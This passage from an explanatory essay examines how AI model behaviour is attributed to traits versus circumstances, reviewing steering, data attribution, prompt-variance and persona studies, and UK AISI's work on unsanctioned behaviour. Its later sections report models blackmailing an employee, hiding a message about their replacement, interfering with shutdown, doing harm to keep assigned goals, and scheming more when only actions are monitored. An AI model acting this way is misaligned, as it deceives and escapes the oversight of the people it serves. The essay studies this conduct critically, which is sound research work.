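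Researchers can also use steering, which means strengthening or weakening an internal feature to see how behaviour changes. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, did this for the "Big Five" personality traits in a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). For each trait, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions. The two reactions in a pair responded to the same situation, but one showed a high level of the trait and the other a low level.

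The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to represent the model's internal activity as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. They looked for features that were active much more often for one kind of reaction than the other. The feature they chose for conscientiousness, for example, was active for 347 of the 500 conscientious reactions and 31 of the others. They then turned each chosen feature up or down while the model gave advice in a new set of situations. For comparison, they prompted the model to adopt a personality. The table shows the percentage of valid answers in which the model chose an option typical of someone high in the trait.

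| Trait | Unsteered | Feature up / down | Personality prompt, high / low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 71 | 78 / 63 | 76 / 61 |
| Conscientiousness | 87 | 90 / 83 | 86 / 82 |
| Extraversion | 45 | 66 / 40 | 57 / 21 |
| Neuroticism | 21 | 44 / 10 | 22 / 13 |
| Openness | 52 | 54 / 52 | 62 / 40 |

All five features moved the choices in the expected direction, though the effect on openness was tiny. At least 94 percent of the answers remained valid. This is good evidence that the features can influence behaviour in many situations, as a disposition should.

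Steering shifted neuroticism by 34 points and the prompts shifted it by 9, while steering shifted openness by 3 and the prompts shifted it by 21. These figures don't show that neuroticism is mostly in the model and openness mostly in the prompt, because they depend on how strongly the researchers chose to steer and how they worded the prompts. Stronger steering or a blunter prompt could reverse either comparison, just as Milgram's situations had a large or small effect depending on which versions one compares.

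Steering also does not separate willingness from skill. When Zhang, Wang and Su tested the steered model on social tasks, increasing extraversion improved its expressive skill but made it worse at managing details. If the email assistant stopped leaking files after some feature was weakened, it might have become more careful or worse at finding files. Asking it to find a harmless file would help show which had happened.

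The internal basis of a trait may also vary with the situation. In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons (single units in the network) that were active more often when the model was prompted for one end of a trait than for the other. They repeated the search with questions on 30 topics and found partly different neurons for different topics. On a simplified map of the results, the two most distant topics within a trait were about as far apart as different traits. This comparison overstates the typical difference between topics because it uses the most distant pair.

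They then steered the model with the neurons from the topics most similar to the question. This scored 9.59 on one test, which rated how well the model expressed the intended personality on a scale from 2 to 10, compared with 9.43 for the best earlier methods that did not retrain the model. So taking the situation into account helped only a little. Still, the finding resembles the if-then profiles of the children at camp, and it is a reason not to assume that a feature found in one situation will explain behaviour in another.

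### Tracing a disposition to its training data

Suppose the new email assistant is more willing to share files because of something in its training. The direct test is to remove a document, retrain the model and see whether it still leaks files. Retraining takes a lot of compute, and the test fails when documents duplicate one another. If the assistant learned to trust anyone who sounds official from 100 identical documents, removing one may change nothing, so each appears irrelevant. The Shapley value would divide the credit equally among them.

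Most methods therefore estimate influence without retraining. One approach calculates how training on each document would change the model's parameters, and whether that change would make the action more likely. Others look for documents that produce similar activity inside the model, have a similar meaning or use the same words.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from these four families. They trained seven base models on five kinds of task and had each method score 1,000 documents in every case. The rankings from gradient-based methods were almost unrelated to those from methods based on similarity of meaning. They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The predictions could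 be more than 75 percent accurate within a family, but rarely passed 65 percent between families.

The study compared the methods with one another and not with retrained models, so it doesn't show which family is right. It does show that "the document that caused this" can mean quite different things. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want.

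Checks against retraining are more informative. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) presents a method that adjusts one copy of a model towards an output and another away from it, then compares how well the two copies predict each training document. The method's scores agreed strongly with the effects measured in models trained from scratch.

Steerling-8B's version is more modest. It retrieves passages that resemble the output, and Madsen and colleagues say that resemblance is not causation. If the assistant leaked a file, the method might return ordinary business emails with attachments. These could help someone check where the assistant's phrasing came from, but they would not explain why the assistant was willing to send the file.

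### Effects that pass through other agents

An agent's action often matters because of how others respond to it. If the email assistant had refused to send the file, a colleague or another AI agent might have sent it anyway. Triantafyllou and colleagues developed a way to separate how much of an action's effect comes through later decisions from how much comes through changes in the world.

In their main example, an AI model recommends treatments for a simulated patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override it. In one simulated case the treatment fails. The researchers estimate an 82 percent probability that it would have succeeded if, at step 10, the clinician had overridden the AI and given drugs that raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation.

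To divide this effect, they first keep the original treatment at step 10 but have the clinician and the AI make the later decisions they would have made if the treatment had been different. This raises the chance of success from 0 to about 37 percent. Changing the treatment as well raises it by another 45 points, to 82 percent. They therefore attribute 45.6 percent of the effect to the later decisions and 54.4 percent to the patient's condition.

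One could also measure the effect on the patient separately, by changing the treatment at step 10 and keeping all later decisions as they were. The two separate effects need not add up to 82 points, for the same reason that the single changes to the email assistant did not add up to 75. Triantafyllou and colleagues get an exact sum by introducing the later decisions first and the effect on the patient second. The opposite order would also give an exact sum, possibly with different shares.

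They use the Shapley value to divide credit between the clinician and the AI for the part that passes through later decisions. Across 8,728 alternative actions in failed cases, the sum of the two separate effects differed from the joint effect by up to 95 percent, whereas the Shapley values always summed to it. The more the simulated clinician trusted the AI, the smaller the clinician's share, reaching zero when the clinician never overrode the AI.

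The researchers suggest using such shares to assign blame. A clinician might be expected to foresee how a treatment affects a patient, but not how an unfamiliar AI would respond. In the example, the clinician would then bear 73.5 percent of the blame. This fits Brink and Nelkin's view that responsibility comes in degrees, but a share of an effect is not automatically a share of blame, and the simulation doesn't measure how much the clinician could have foreseen.

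The method can also assign a zero share to an agent that works only through others. In a second experiment, a language model told two simulated robots which objects to collect and where to deliver them. When the researchers made one robot pick up a different object, the language model changed its instructions, but its share of the effect was zero because only the robots could act on the world directly. The method would also assign a zero share to an AI manager that tells other agents to leak files.

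All these figures depend on knowing what would have happened under different conditions. Different causal models can fit the same records but imply different answers, just as Milgram's percentages could describe two very different populations. Triantafyllou and colleagues make assumptions that leave only one answer, but acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice.

### What an attribution score cannot predict

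The Shapley value for willingness in the email example is 0.35, but restoring the old level of willingness would lower the chance of a leak by 0.60, from 0.80 to 0.20. A company that took 0.35 as the benefit of retraining the model would badly underestimate it. In a different assistant, the three changes might add 0.35, 0.20 and 0.20 to the starting chance of 0.05. The Shapley values would be the same, but restoring the old level of willingness would lower the chance of a leak only to 0.45.

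Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers every method that meets two conditions. The method's scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, and when a model only adds up its inputs, the method must score each input as if it stood alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, meet both conditions.

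Suppose we rate the urgency of an email from 0 to 10. The assistant leaks the file 5 percent of the time at 0, which is the baseline, and 45 percent of the time at 5. If nothing else varies, urgency must get a score of 0.40, the difference between the two rates. With urgency at 6, one assistant with these rates might leak more often, while another might leak less often because it treats the email as suspicious. Urgency at 5 gets the same score for both assistants, so we can't use the score to predict the effect of slightly more urgency.

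The theorem shows that this can happen for any two patterns of behaviour near the case in question, provided the models are flexible enough, as neural networks are. If someone uses the scores to tell the two patterns apart, their minimum probabilities of correctly identifying each one can't add up to more than 1. The scores therefore guarantee no better a total than tossing a coin, which gives exactly 1.

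This is a worst case, and the problem might be less severe in real models. But when Bilodeau and colleagues tested neural networks on eight standard datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were little better than guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output. Plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method they tried was close to guessing. Steerling-8B's trained mask doesn't remove this problem, because the model's input scores still come from Integrated Gradients.

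Later results are also pessimistic. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that no useful local explanation of this kind can exist for arbitrarily complex models, even if the provider is trying to help. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) includes a computer-checked proof about inputs that tend to vary together. Suppose urgent emails usually come from senior staff. Training the assistant twice might produce two versions that perform equally well, one responding to urgency and the other to seniority. Any method that gives the same answer for both versions must either rank the two inputs wrongly for one version or leave them unranked.

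One can still find out what a particular change would do. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times with the relevant input changed. For the email assistant, that means giving it the same request at several levels of urgency and counting how often it sends the file.

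## How much of a language model's behaviour varies with the prompt

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, compared the effects of prompt and model using a standard test of creativity. They asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, worded the request in 10 ways, and ran each combination 100 times.

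A language model usually picks each piece of text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. The repeated runs show how much the behaviour varies by chance.

An automated system rated the originality of each idea from 1 to 5, and Haase and colleagues averaged the ratings within each answer. They also counted the ideas. They then treated each score as a sum:

Yₘₚᵣ = μ + αₘ + βₚ + (αβ)ₘₚ + εₘₚᵣ

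Y is the score of model m on run r with prompt p, and μ is the overall average. α is how far the model's scores tend to be above or below that average, and β is the same for the prompt. (αβ) is a single term, not a product, for the interaction between the model and the prompt, and ε is the variation between runs. The shares of variance, in percent, were as follows.

| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
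|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.94 | 51.25 |
| Prompt | 36.43 | 4.22 |
| Interaction of model and prompt | 12.07 | 10.83 |
| Repeated sampling | 10.56 | 33.70 |

The prompt that did best on average began by telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet. It raised Grok 4.1's originality score from 3.52 with the plain request to 4.39, but Llama 3.3 70B's only from 3.39 to 3.51. If the effects of model and prompt were additive, Grok would have scored about 3.99 with this prompt and Llama about 3.72. The interaction terms are the differences between the actual scores and these, about +0.40 for Grok and −0.21 for Llama.

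Some of the interaction would remain on any scale, because the models, like the yarrow plants, changed rank, in their case from one prompt to another. Grok came first of the 12 when told it was the most creative person on the planet, and eleventh when told to think step by step.

### What the creativity shares depend on

The shares depend on which prompts the researchers chose. Five of the ten were the plain request and four minor variations on it, such as one with spelling mistakes. Haase and colleagues' published averages imply that with only these five, the prompt's share for originality would have been about 10 percent instead of 36, and the model's about two-thirds. Adding a prompt that asked for the dullest possible ideas would presumably have raised the prompt's share.

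The published margins of error don't include the uncertainty from the choice of models and prompts. The 95 percent interval for the prompt's share runs only from 35.8 to 37.1 percent, but Haase and colleagues calculated it by resampling the runs within each combination of model and prompt. It shows how much the figure might change if someone repeated the experiment with the same 12 models and 10 prompts.

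The prompt's share for the number of ideas is only 4 percent because the models differed so much from one another. Two of OpenAI's models averaged more than 150 ideas, while most of the others averaged fewer than 50. The prompts still had large effects. The "most creative person" prompt reduced the number of ideas from every one of the 12 models, and the average fell from 58 to 20. None of the prompts asked for a particular number, and one that asked for exactly five ideas would have removed most of the differences between models.

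Repeated sampling accounts for a third of the variance in the number of ideas, but this is an average over very different models. With the plain request, GPT 5.1 gave an average of 216 ideas (standard deviation 132), while Mistral Nemo gave 11 (standard deviation 1.5). Sampling's share also depends on what counts as one observation. If Haase and colleagues had averaged each set of 100 runs before dividing up the variance in originality, sampling would have accounted for about 0.1 percent of it instead of 10.56 percent.

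Originality depends at least partly on capacity, so it would be a mistake to call the model's share character. Haase and colleagues describe the "most creative person" prompt as revealing "latent creative capacity" in some models. On that reading, Grok could already have produced more original ideas, and the plain request measured its typical performance instead of its maximum. Llama's small improvement is harder to interpret, because the model may have been unable to produce better ideas or may not have responded to flattery about its creativity.

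The prompt may also have changed what the models left out. Originality is averaged over all the ideas in an answer, so a model can raise its score by leaving out the ordinary ones, even if its best idea is no better than before. The score therefore depends on a model's judgement about when to stop as well as its inventiveness.

Some of the variation attributed to the model may come from its situation. Haase and colleagues used each provider's default settings, including the one that controls how randomly the model chooses words, and some providers may add their own instructions. They count all of this as part of the model because that is what a customer gets. But two copies of the same network with different settings could then count as two models.

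### Individuality as an interaction

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, draw the line around individual character differently. They asked 10 models to rate more than 100,000 English words on 14 scales, such as how exciting, concrete or masculine a word is. Each model rated each word five times on each scale, for a total of about 74.9 million ratings. Their equation has the same form as the one for the plastic bottle, with words in place of prompts:

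rating = overall average + word + model + (model and word together) + chance

The word term covers what the models agree on, such as that "table" is more concrete than "justice", and it accounted for 32.1 percent of the variance on average. The interaction, meaning how a particular model rates a particular word after allowing for the other terms, accounted for an average of 16.9 percent, ranging from 4.8 percent for how positive a word is to 34.0 percent for how masculine or feminine it is. The remaining half or so was divided between chance and the models' general tendencies to give high or low ratings.

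Kriegmair and Wulff count only the interaction as individuality. Suppose one model rates every word half a point more masculine than the other models do. It may just favour high numbers, as some people tick "agree" whatever the question. If another model rates "surgeon" as unusually masculine and "lawyer" as unusually neutral every time, a general habit with numbers can't explain the pattern. The argument resembles Mischel and Shoda's case for if-then profiles. The five repetitions, like the long hours of observation at the summer camp, make it possible to tell a lasting peculiarity from chance.

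They also tested whether each model's peculiarities were related across scales. They tried to predict a model's unusual ratings on one scale from its unusual ratings on the other 13, and then from those of other models. On average, a model's own ratings explained between 1.7 and 3.4 times as much of the variance as another model's did. The peculiarities are therefore unlikely to be 14 unrelated quirks, one for each set of instructions.

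But counting only the interaction seems too strict. A judge who gives long sentences for every crime is harsh, even if they rank the crimes exactly as everyone else does. A model's general tendency to rate high or low could likewise be a real disposition, or just a habit of choosing high or low numbers. One way to tell is to ask the question in both directions. Kriegmair and Wulff did this for one scale. They had models rate how positive and how negative each word was, then subtracted one rating from the other so that any general tendency to give high numbers would cancel out.

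In the plastic bottle results, individuality accounts for 12 percent of the variance in originality if it is defined as only the interaction, and 53 percent if it also includes each model's general level.

A stable interaction can also reflect capacity, as when a model consistently misjudges a rare word it has learned little about. The models rated single words without context, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the peculiarities would persist with more context, or whether they predict how a model behaves when someone asks it for help.

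### Whether a persona is circumstance or character

People often give a model a persona, an instruction about what sort of character to be, and this can have a large effect on its behaviour. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) combined five models with five personas: neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate. Each of the 25 combinations answered questions from an online forum and judged which of two answers by others was kinder. The researchers turned these judgements into a kindness score for each combination, giving more weight to judges that scored well themselves. The persona accounted for 79 percent of the variance in the scores and the underlying model for 21 percent.

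Unlike Haase and colleagues, they did not report an interaction. Their formula has only two parts:

Var(T) = E[Var(T | m)] + Var[E(T | m)]

T is the kindness score and m is the model. The last term is the variance of the models' averages, which gave the 21 percent. The other term is the average variance within a model, which includes every difference that appears when the same model changes persona. The 79 percent therefore includes any interaction between model and persona.

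Two imaginary models show how much this can matter.

| | Neutral persona | Empathetic persona |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 8 |
| Model B | 4 | 4 |

The variance of these four scores is 3, of which the model, the persona and their interaction each contribute 1. Chang and colleagues' formula would count the interaction in the persona's share, attributing 33 percent of the variance to the model and 67 percent to the persona. Starting from the personas' averages instead would reverse these shares. The 21 percent is therefore the minimum share attributable to the underlying models, and how much larger that share could be depends on the interaction, which Chang and colleagues did not separate.

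They take the 21 percent as evidence that models have dispositions that persist across prompts. That seems right, at least for these five models and personas, although errors in estimating the scores also contribute to both shares. It is less clear what the 79 percent measures.

If the agent is the trained network, a persona is an outside instruction, like the exam question that told a student to defend Castro, and the 79 percent is situational. But Chang and colleagues define a "model" as a language model together with its persona, which makes the persona part of the agent. This is also reasonable, because if a company puts the same persona at the start of every conversation, its assistant has a stable tendency to act in certain ways. The people who talk to the assistant may be unable to remove the persona, so to them it looks like part of the assistant's character.

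In another of their experiments, they prompted a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a list of principles about being loving, and compared it with a copy that other researchers had trained on the same principles. On the same scale, the original model scored 1426, the prompted version 1579 and the trained version 1573. Nobody could tell from these scores which version had been trained to be loving and which had been prompted.

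If someone removes the instructions, the trained version should stay loving and the instructed one should go back to about 1426. This suggests treating a persona as character if it stays the same across all the situations being compared, and as circumstance if it varies between them. The same persona can therefore be character in a study of one company's assistant and circumstance in a study of the underlying network, so researchers have to classify it before they calculate the percentages.

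### A picnic or a bad smell

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' moral choices change with details that should make no difference. Philosophers such as Doris have used similar effects in people to argue against robust traits. Shaw and colleagues collected 30 short texts and 30 images that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. The texts described, for example, a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. The researchers placed a text or image before a moral choice, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run.

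Unlike Milgram's participants, each model could be tested on every version, so any differences were within the same agent. The most striking result came from Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. In clear-cut cases, an unpleasant text lowered its probability of choosing the right action by more than 30 percentage points on average, compared with no text.

Most of that drop had little to do with unpleasantness, since pleasant and neutral texts also made this model behave worse. Compared with a neutral text, unpleasant texts caused an average drop of only a little over 10 points in the most affected model. So the 30-point drop mainly shows that adding an unrelated story disrupts a small model, which may be a failure of capacity. The smaller difference between unpleasant and neutral texts is better evidence that mood matters. Images had a weaker effect, and unpleasant ones lowered moral choices by less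 than 2 points on average.

The effects also differed between models. When Shaw and colleagues asked whether other people's actions were wrong, unpleasant texts raised Qwen3 4B's likelihood of judging them wrong by more than 15 points compared with neutral texts, while GPT-4.1's answers hardly changed. The only other models in the main text experiments were Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, both about as small as Qwen3 4B, so the results are weak evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026.

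Telling the models to ignore irrelevant details did not reliably help, and it made two of them more sensitive to those details. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it. In one case, after a passage about a messy roommate, Qwen3 4B reasoned that the user might be in a bad mood, which could influence the user's decision. The model seems to have been predicting what someone would do after such an experience, and the roommate is relevant to that prediction. A model may therefore look morally unstable when it is making a sensible prediction in response to a question the researchers did not mean to ask.

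Shaw and colleagues conclude that models do not have stable value systems, and they caution against assuming that models have character traits in the way people do. The first conclusion is too strong for GPT-4.1, whose judgements of other people barely moved. Whether a shift of 10 points rules out a stable tendency depends on how consistent a tendency must be to count as stable, as it does for compassion in people.

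### Simulated people who stay the same

Personas create the opposite problem when researchers use models to simulate people, because the simulated people may change too little from one situation to another. In daily life, behaviour usually varies more within each person than between people. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern on Reddit. For each of 1,667 users, they took three posts from different forums and had a language model estimate the user's personality, values and attitudes from each post. About 74 percent of the variance in these estimates was within users and 26 percent between them.

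Most of the 26 percent between-person share was an artefact of averaging. When writers don't differ, averages of three posts still have a third of the variance of single posts, so a calculation that ignores this gives a between-person share of about 25 percent by chance alone. Harry and Feng (2026) corrected for this in *Personas Are Not People* and found that only about 1 percent of the variance in the Big Five traits was between users.

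They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 play each of these users and rate the same traits. In one version, the model received only a fixed description of the user. In another, it also received the forum's name. In a third, which Harry and Feng designed as an improvement, a separate step chose an identity to suit the forum, such as someone withdrawn or socially confident.

| | Share of variance between people |
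|---|---|
| Real users | 1% |
| Fixed persona | 91% |
| Fixed persona, forum named | 80% |
| Identity chosen to suit the forum | 29% |

The 91 percent is unsurprising because the model did not know which forum the person was posting in. The 80 percent is more informative because the model could have adapted its response to the forum and mostly did not. But someone who posts in a forum about depression usually has a reason for posting that day, and the model cannot learn that reason from the forum's name alone.

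The real users are also a poor basis for comparison. Harry and colleagues estimated each trait in two ways, and the two estimates correlated at only 0.06 on average, so much of the variation within users is probably measurement error. Some of it does seem real, since posts about personal finance showed more concern with achievement than posts in a general forum, as the researchers had predicted. Still, the between-person shares of 18 to 58 percent from studies of daily life are a better guide to how much people differ. Simulated people, at 80 percent, are more consistent than that, but the gap is much smaller than the table suggests.

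Models may also fail to adapt to the person they are talking to. Harry and colleagues gave three older models descriptions of the user, such as someone anxious who needed reassurance or someone ambitious who was keen to act. Adding a description changed the models' answers, but the answers differed little between descriptions. The researchers call this being "state-blind". However, they compared the answers by meaning, and a good adviser might give both users the same advice in a different tone.

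The version with changing identities came closest to the real users on the share of variance, but it was no better than the other two at predicting how a particular user differed from similar people in a particular forum. For all three versions, the correlation between simulated and real differences was below 0.03 on average. The test could not reliably detect correlations below about 0.04, so it does not show which version is best.

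In a second test, Harry and Feng tried to reproduce a survey of 829 Black Americans about advertisements for a clinical trial. The survey had found that the appeal of a blood-pressure theme depended on how much people trusted the healthcare system. Simulations with fixed personas matched the direction of five of the six effects that made up this pattern. When they added one sentence about the advertisement's theme, the simulations matched none, so an estimate of how person and situation interact can depend on a single line of the prompt.

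Harry and Feng also prove that a fixed persona can't reproduce the peculiarities of one person's response to a situation, however detailed the persona or capable the model. The proof assumes that the persona contains no information about those peculiarities. Most personas list general traits, so they fit the assumption fairly well, but one based on the person's behaviour in several situations would not. For example, a fixed persona for Child 9 at the summer camp could describe how the child's behaviour changes with the situation, by stating that the child reacts aggressively to warnings from adults but not to friendly approaches from other children.

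## Which circumstances change AI models' unsanctioned behaviour

Comparing whole prompts, as in the plastic bottle test, doesn't show which feature of a prompt made the difference. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, therefore varied 12 features independently. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) reports 628,653 runs with 23 language models in 11 simulated workplaces. The researchers wanted to know which circumstances make a model more likely to act against the wishes of the people it works for, and whether these are the ones that would matter to an agent with its own goals.

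They call such acts unsanctioned behaviour, meaning that a model acts on its own initiative in a way that violates norms or human intentions. For example, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages might hide one recommending that the company stop using the assistant. They avoided the word "misaligned" because it implies that the model's values differ from people's, and their observations often allowed other explanations. Another language model, GPT-5, judged each run against a written description of the act.

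### The criticism that prompted the design

Several earlier studies had reported alarming conduct. In one by the AI company Anthropic, a model working as an email assistant found out about an employee's affair and used it for blackmail. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), also from UK AISI, argued that research of this kind was not rigorous enough to show whether models scheme, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals people don't want them to have.

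They compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Trainers collected impressive anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

Summerfield and colleagues made four complaints about research on scheming. Much of the evidence was anecdotal, studies often lacked hypotheses and control conditions, nobody had clearly defined scheming, and researchers used words such as "pretending" that their findings didn't justify. The missing controls matter most for explaining behaviour. In some tests, a model receives contradictory instructions, such as to solve as many problems as possible and to shut itself down, and sometimes keeps solving problems. Summerfield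 and colleagues suggested a harmless equivalent as a control, in which a model must recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If it wavers just as much between desserts, the shutdown test shows only that models handle contradictory instructions unpredictably.

They also doubt that a model's behaviour in an elaborate fiction reveals much about its propensities, since an actor who plays a gangster convincingly may be law-abiding. They conclude that researchers should find out which conditions produce the behaviour and how often it occurs. *Propensity Inference* is largely an attempt to do that.

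### Strategic and non-strategic factors

Järviniemi and colleagues divided their 12 factors into two groups of six.

| Factor | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|
| **Strategic** | |
| Goal instruction | Whether the prompt gives the AI a goal |
| Goal conflict | Whether people in the scenario want something at odds with that goal |
| Threat | Whether the AI faces replacement or restriction |
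| Oversight | Whether someone will review its actions |
| Efficacy | Whether the unsanctioned act would work |
| Reasoning privacy | Whether people can read its reasoning |
| **Non-strategic** | |
| Anti-misalignment instruction | Whether the prompt forbids acts that people would not want |
| Independence instruction | Whether the AI should act alone or consult people |
| Reasoning instruction | How the AI should think about the task |
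| Filler | How much irrelevant material the scenario contains |
| Date | When the scenario takes place |
| Reasoning tag | The label the AI should put around its written reasoning |

The distinction comes from the instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom helped to develop. It holds that agents with almost any final goal have reason to stay in operation and acquire resources, because doing so helps them reach that goal. The strategic factors change how useful the unsanctioned act would be to such an agent. However, Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that none of the thesis's leading defences establishes a version strong enough to show that AI systems will disempower humanity. The factors are still worth testing, because a particular model might respond to them even if agents in general would not.

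Järviniemi and colleagues say that their classification is a judgement call. The goal instruction, for example, is hard to classify. In one version, the prompt tells the model to put practical outcomes above abstract principles and to be wary of actions that could harm the company. A model that then ignores a request because it might cost the company money could be pursuing a goal strategically or just following instructions. Counting the goal instruction as an ordinary instruction would lower the strategic factors' share of the explanation, even though the models' behaviour would be the same.

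### Why they compared changes instead of rates

The rate at which a model misbehaves in a test is hard to interpret. Suppose a model interferes with its own shutdown in a scenario researchers designed to produce that behaviour. It may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the researchers may have found one of many strange situations in which they could get it to do almost anything. Removing the threat to the model while keeping everything else the same would help show which. If a newer model interferes less often, it may have a weaker tendency to preserve itself, or it may be less inclined to interfere with anything people have set up. Researchers could investigate this by comparing cases where interfering would save the model with cases where it would not.

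A low rate can also conceal a lack of capacity. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied a model that could keep its goal only by doing harm. They split the rate of harmful acts into two parts:

harmful acts = chance of resolving the conflict × chance that the resolution is harmful

The model resolves the conflict if it either does the harm or refuses. A 10 percent rate of harm could mean that the model always resolves the conflict and does harm one time in ten, or that it resolves the conflict in only a fifth of runs and does harm in half of those. When the model tested, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, had to work as an agent over several steps, low rates of harm came mostly from runs in which it neither did the harm nor refused. A safety team that saw only the low rate might wrongly conclude that the model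 was refusing.

Rates of misaligned behaviour still help someone choosing between models. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models through 35 workplace scenarios and found a gap of 62 percentage points between the most and least misaligned. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was close to zero. But every scenario contained a threat to the agent, so these rates alone can't show how much the threats contributed to them.

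### The equation

In each run, Järviniemi and colleagues set every factor at random, independently of the others. They then fitted an equation of the same kind as the models of the Castro essays and of obedience in Milgram's laboratory:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here p is the probability of the unsanctioned act, b is the starting level for a particular model in a particular environment, and each c is how much a factor's current setting adds. Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds.

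Suppose a goal instruction and a goal conflict each multiply the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by 1.5. A model that starts at 10 percent rises to 14 percent with one of them and 20 percent with both. A model that starts at 50 percent rises to 60 percent with one and 69 percent with both. The researchers prefer odds to percentage points because a rise from 1 to 5 percent seems much more important than one from 50 to 54.

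The equation has no interaction terms, so a conflict multiplies the odds by the same number whether or not the prompt has given the model a goal. That is a strong assumption, since a conflict might have a larger effect on a model that has been told what to pursue. The researchers checked only whether efficacy had a larger effect in certain conditions, such as when there was a goal or no oversight, and found nothing significant. They expected other interactions to be small and to average out across models and environments. But averaging can hide real interactions, just as an average over all the children at summer camp would have hidden their if-then profiles.

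Jaipersaud and Creager offer some evidence that effects can add on the log-odds scale. They had Qwen judge which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms was more severe, then used its answers to score each goal's importance and each harm's severity. An additive rule combining the two scores explained more than half of the variation in Qwen's log-odds of choosing harm, in cases they had not used to fit the rule. That is a lot for two scores to explain, but the result concerns one model answering short questions, and interactions could account for much of the remaining variation.

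### The share for strategic factors

To compare the two groups of factors, Järviniemi and colleagues fitted the equation to each model's behaviour four times. They used only the strategic factors (A), only the non-strategic factors (B), all 12 (C), and none (D). Each letter stands for a log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the fitted equation assigns to what the model actually did. A higher value means a better fit. Subtracting D from the other three gives the improvements A′, B′ and C′, and the share for strategic factors is

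share = (A′ − B′ + C′) / (2C′)

This is a Shapley value with two players. The strategic factors improve the fit by A′ if they enter first and by C′ − B′ if they enter second. Dividing the average of these, (A′ + C′ − B′)/2, by the total improvement C′ gives the formula. For example, if A′ is 60, B′ is 50 and C′ is 100, the strategic factors add 60 when they enter first and 50 when they enter second. The average is 55, so their share is 0.55.

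The order matters in this example because the two groups overlap. Their separate improvements add up to 110 instead of 100. In the actual study, the overlap should be small because the researchers varied the factors independently.

### What changed the models' behaviour

Six of the 23 models produced too little evidence to estimate the strategic share. For most of the other 17, it was between 30 and 70 percent, and on average it was slightly over half.

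Among the strategic factors, goal instructions and goal conflicts had the largest effects, each multiplying the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by roughly 1.5. In separate analyses of the 253 combinations of model and environment, 92 percent of the statistically significant effects of these two factors were in the expected direction. Among the non-strategic factors, instructions to avoid misaligned acts and to consult people when in doubt were the most influential.

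Threats and private reasoning had less consistent effects, and the effects of oversight were even less consistent. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) also found mixed effects of oversight across 400 scenarios. Several models schemed more when they learned that someone was monitoring their actions but not their reasoning.

Whether the unsanctioned act would work made little difference to the models' behaviour. A person who hides a report to stop the boss from reading it has less reason to do so if the boss already has a copy. Järviniemi and colleagues take the result as some evidence that models respond more to striking features of the story than to the consequences of their acts. But they often described conflicts and threats over several paragraphs, while the clue about whether the act would work could be as slight as a calendar entry showing that two people would meet later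 that day, so some models may have missed it.

The researchers also divided the models into four groups by capability. The most capable group included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken. The strategic share showed no clear trend across the groups. More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflict, though individual models varied a lot.

### What the share depends on

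A factor's share depends on how often each of its settings occurs, as with the two clerks under pressure. The researchers deliberately favoured settings they expected to produce unsanctioned behaviour. The prompt contained a goal in 89 percent of runs, and the scenario contained a conflict in 75 percent, while only 15 percent of runs included an instruction against unwanted or misaligned acts.

For a factor that is either present or absent and has a modest effect, the improvement in fit is roughly proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the fraction of runs in which the factor is present. This product is about 0.10 when q is 0.89 and 0.25 when q is 0.5. If half of the runs had included a goal, the goal instruction would have improved the fit about two and a half times as much, with the same odds ratio. More frequent instructions against misaligned acts would have raised the other group's share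 in the same way.

The non-strategic factors also had more opportunity to fit chance variation, because they had 34 possible settings in total and the strategic factors had 19. The researchers think correcting for this would raise the strategic share slightly. Strategic factors were also missing more often from the six basic scenarios behind the 11 environments, in six cases compared with one for non-strategic factors.

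UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary for general readers, calls the difference between the groups "somewhat arbitrary" because other factors could have produced a different split. The odds ratios are more informative because, if the equation is right, an odds ratio of 1.5 doesn't depend on how often a conflict occurs.

### Circular analysis

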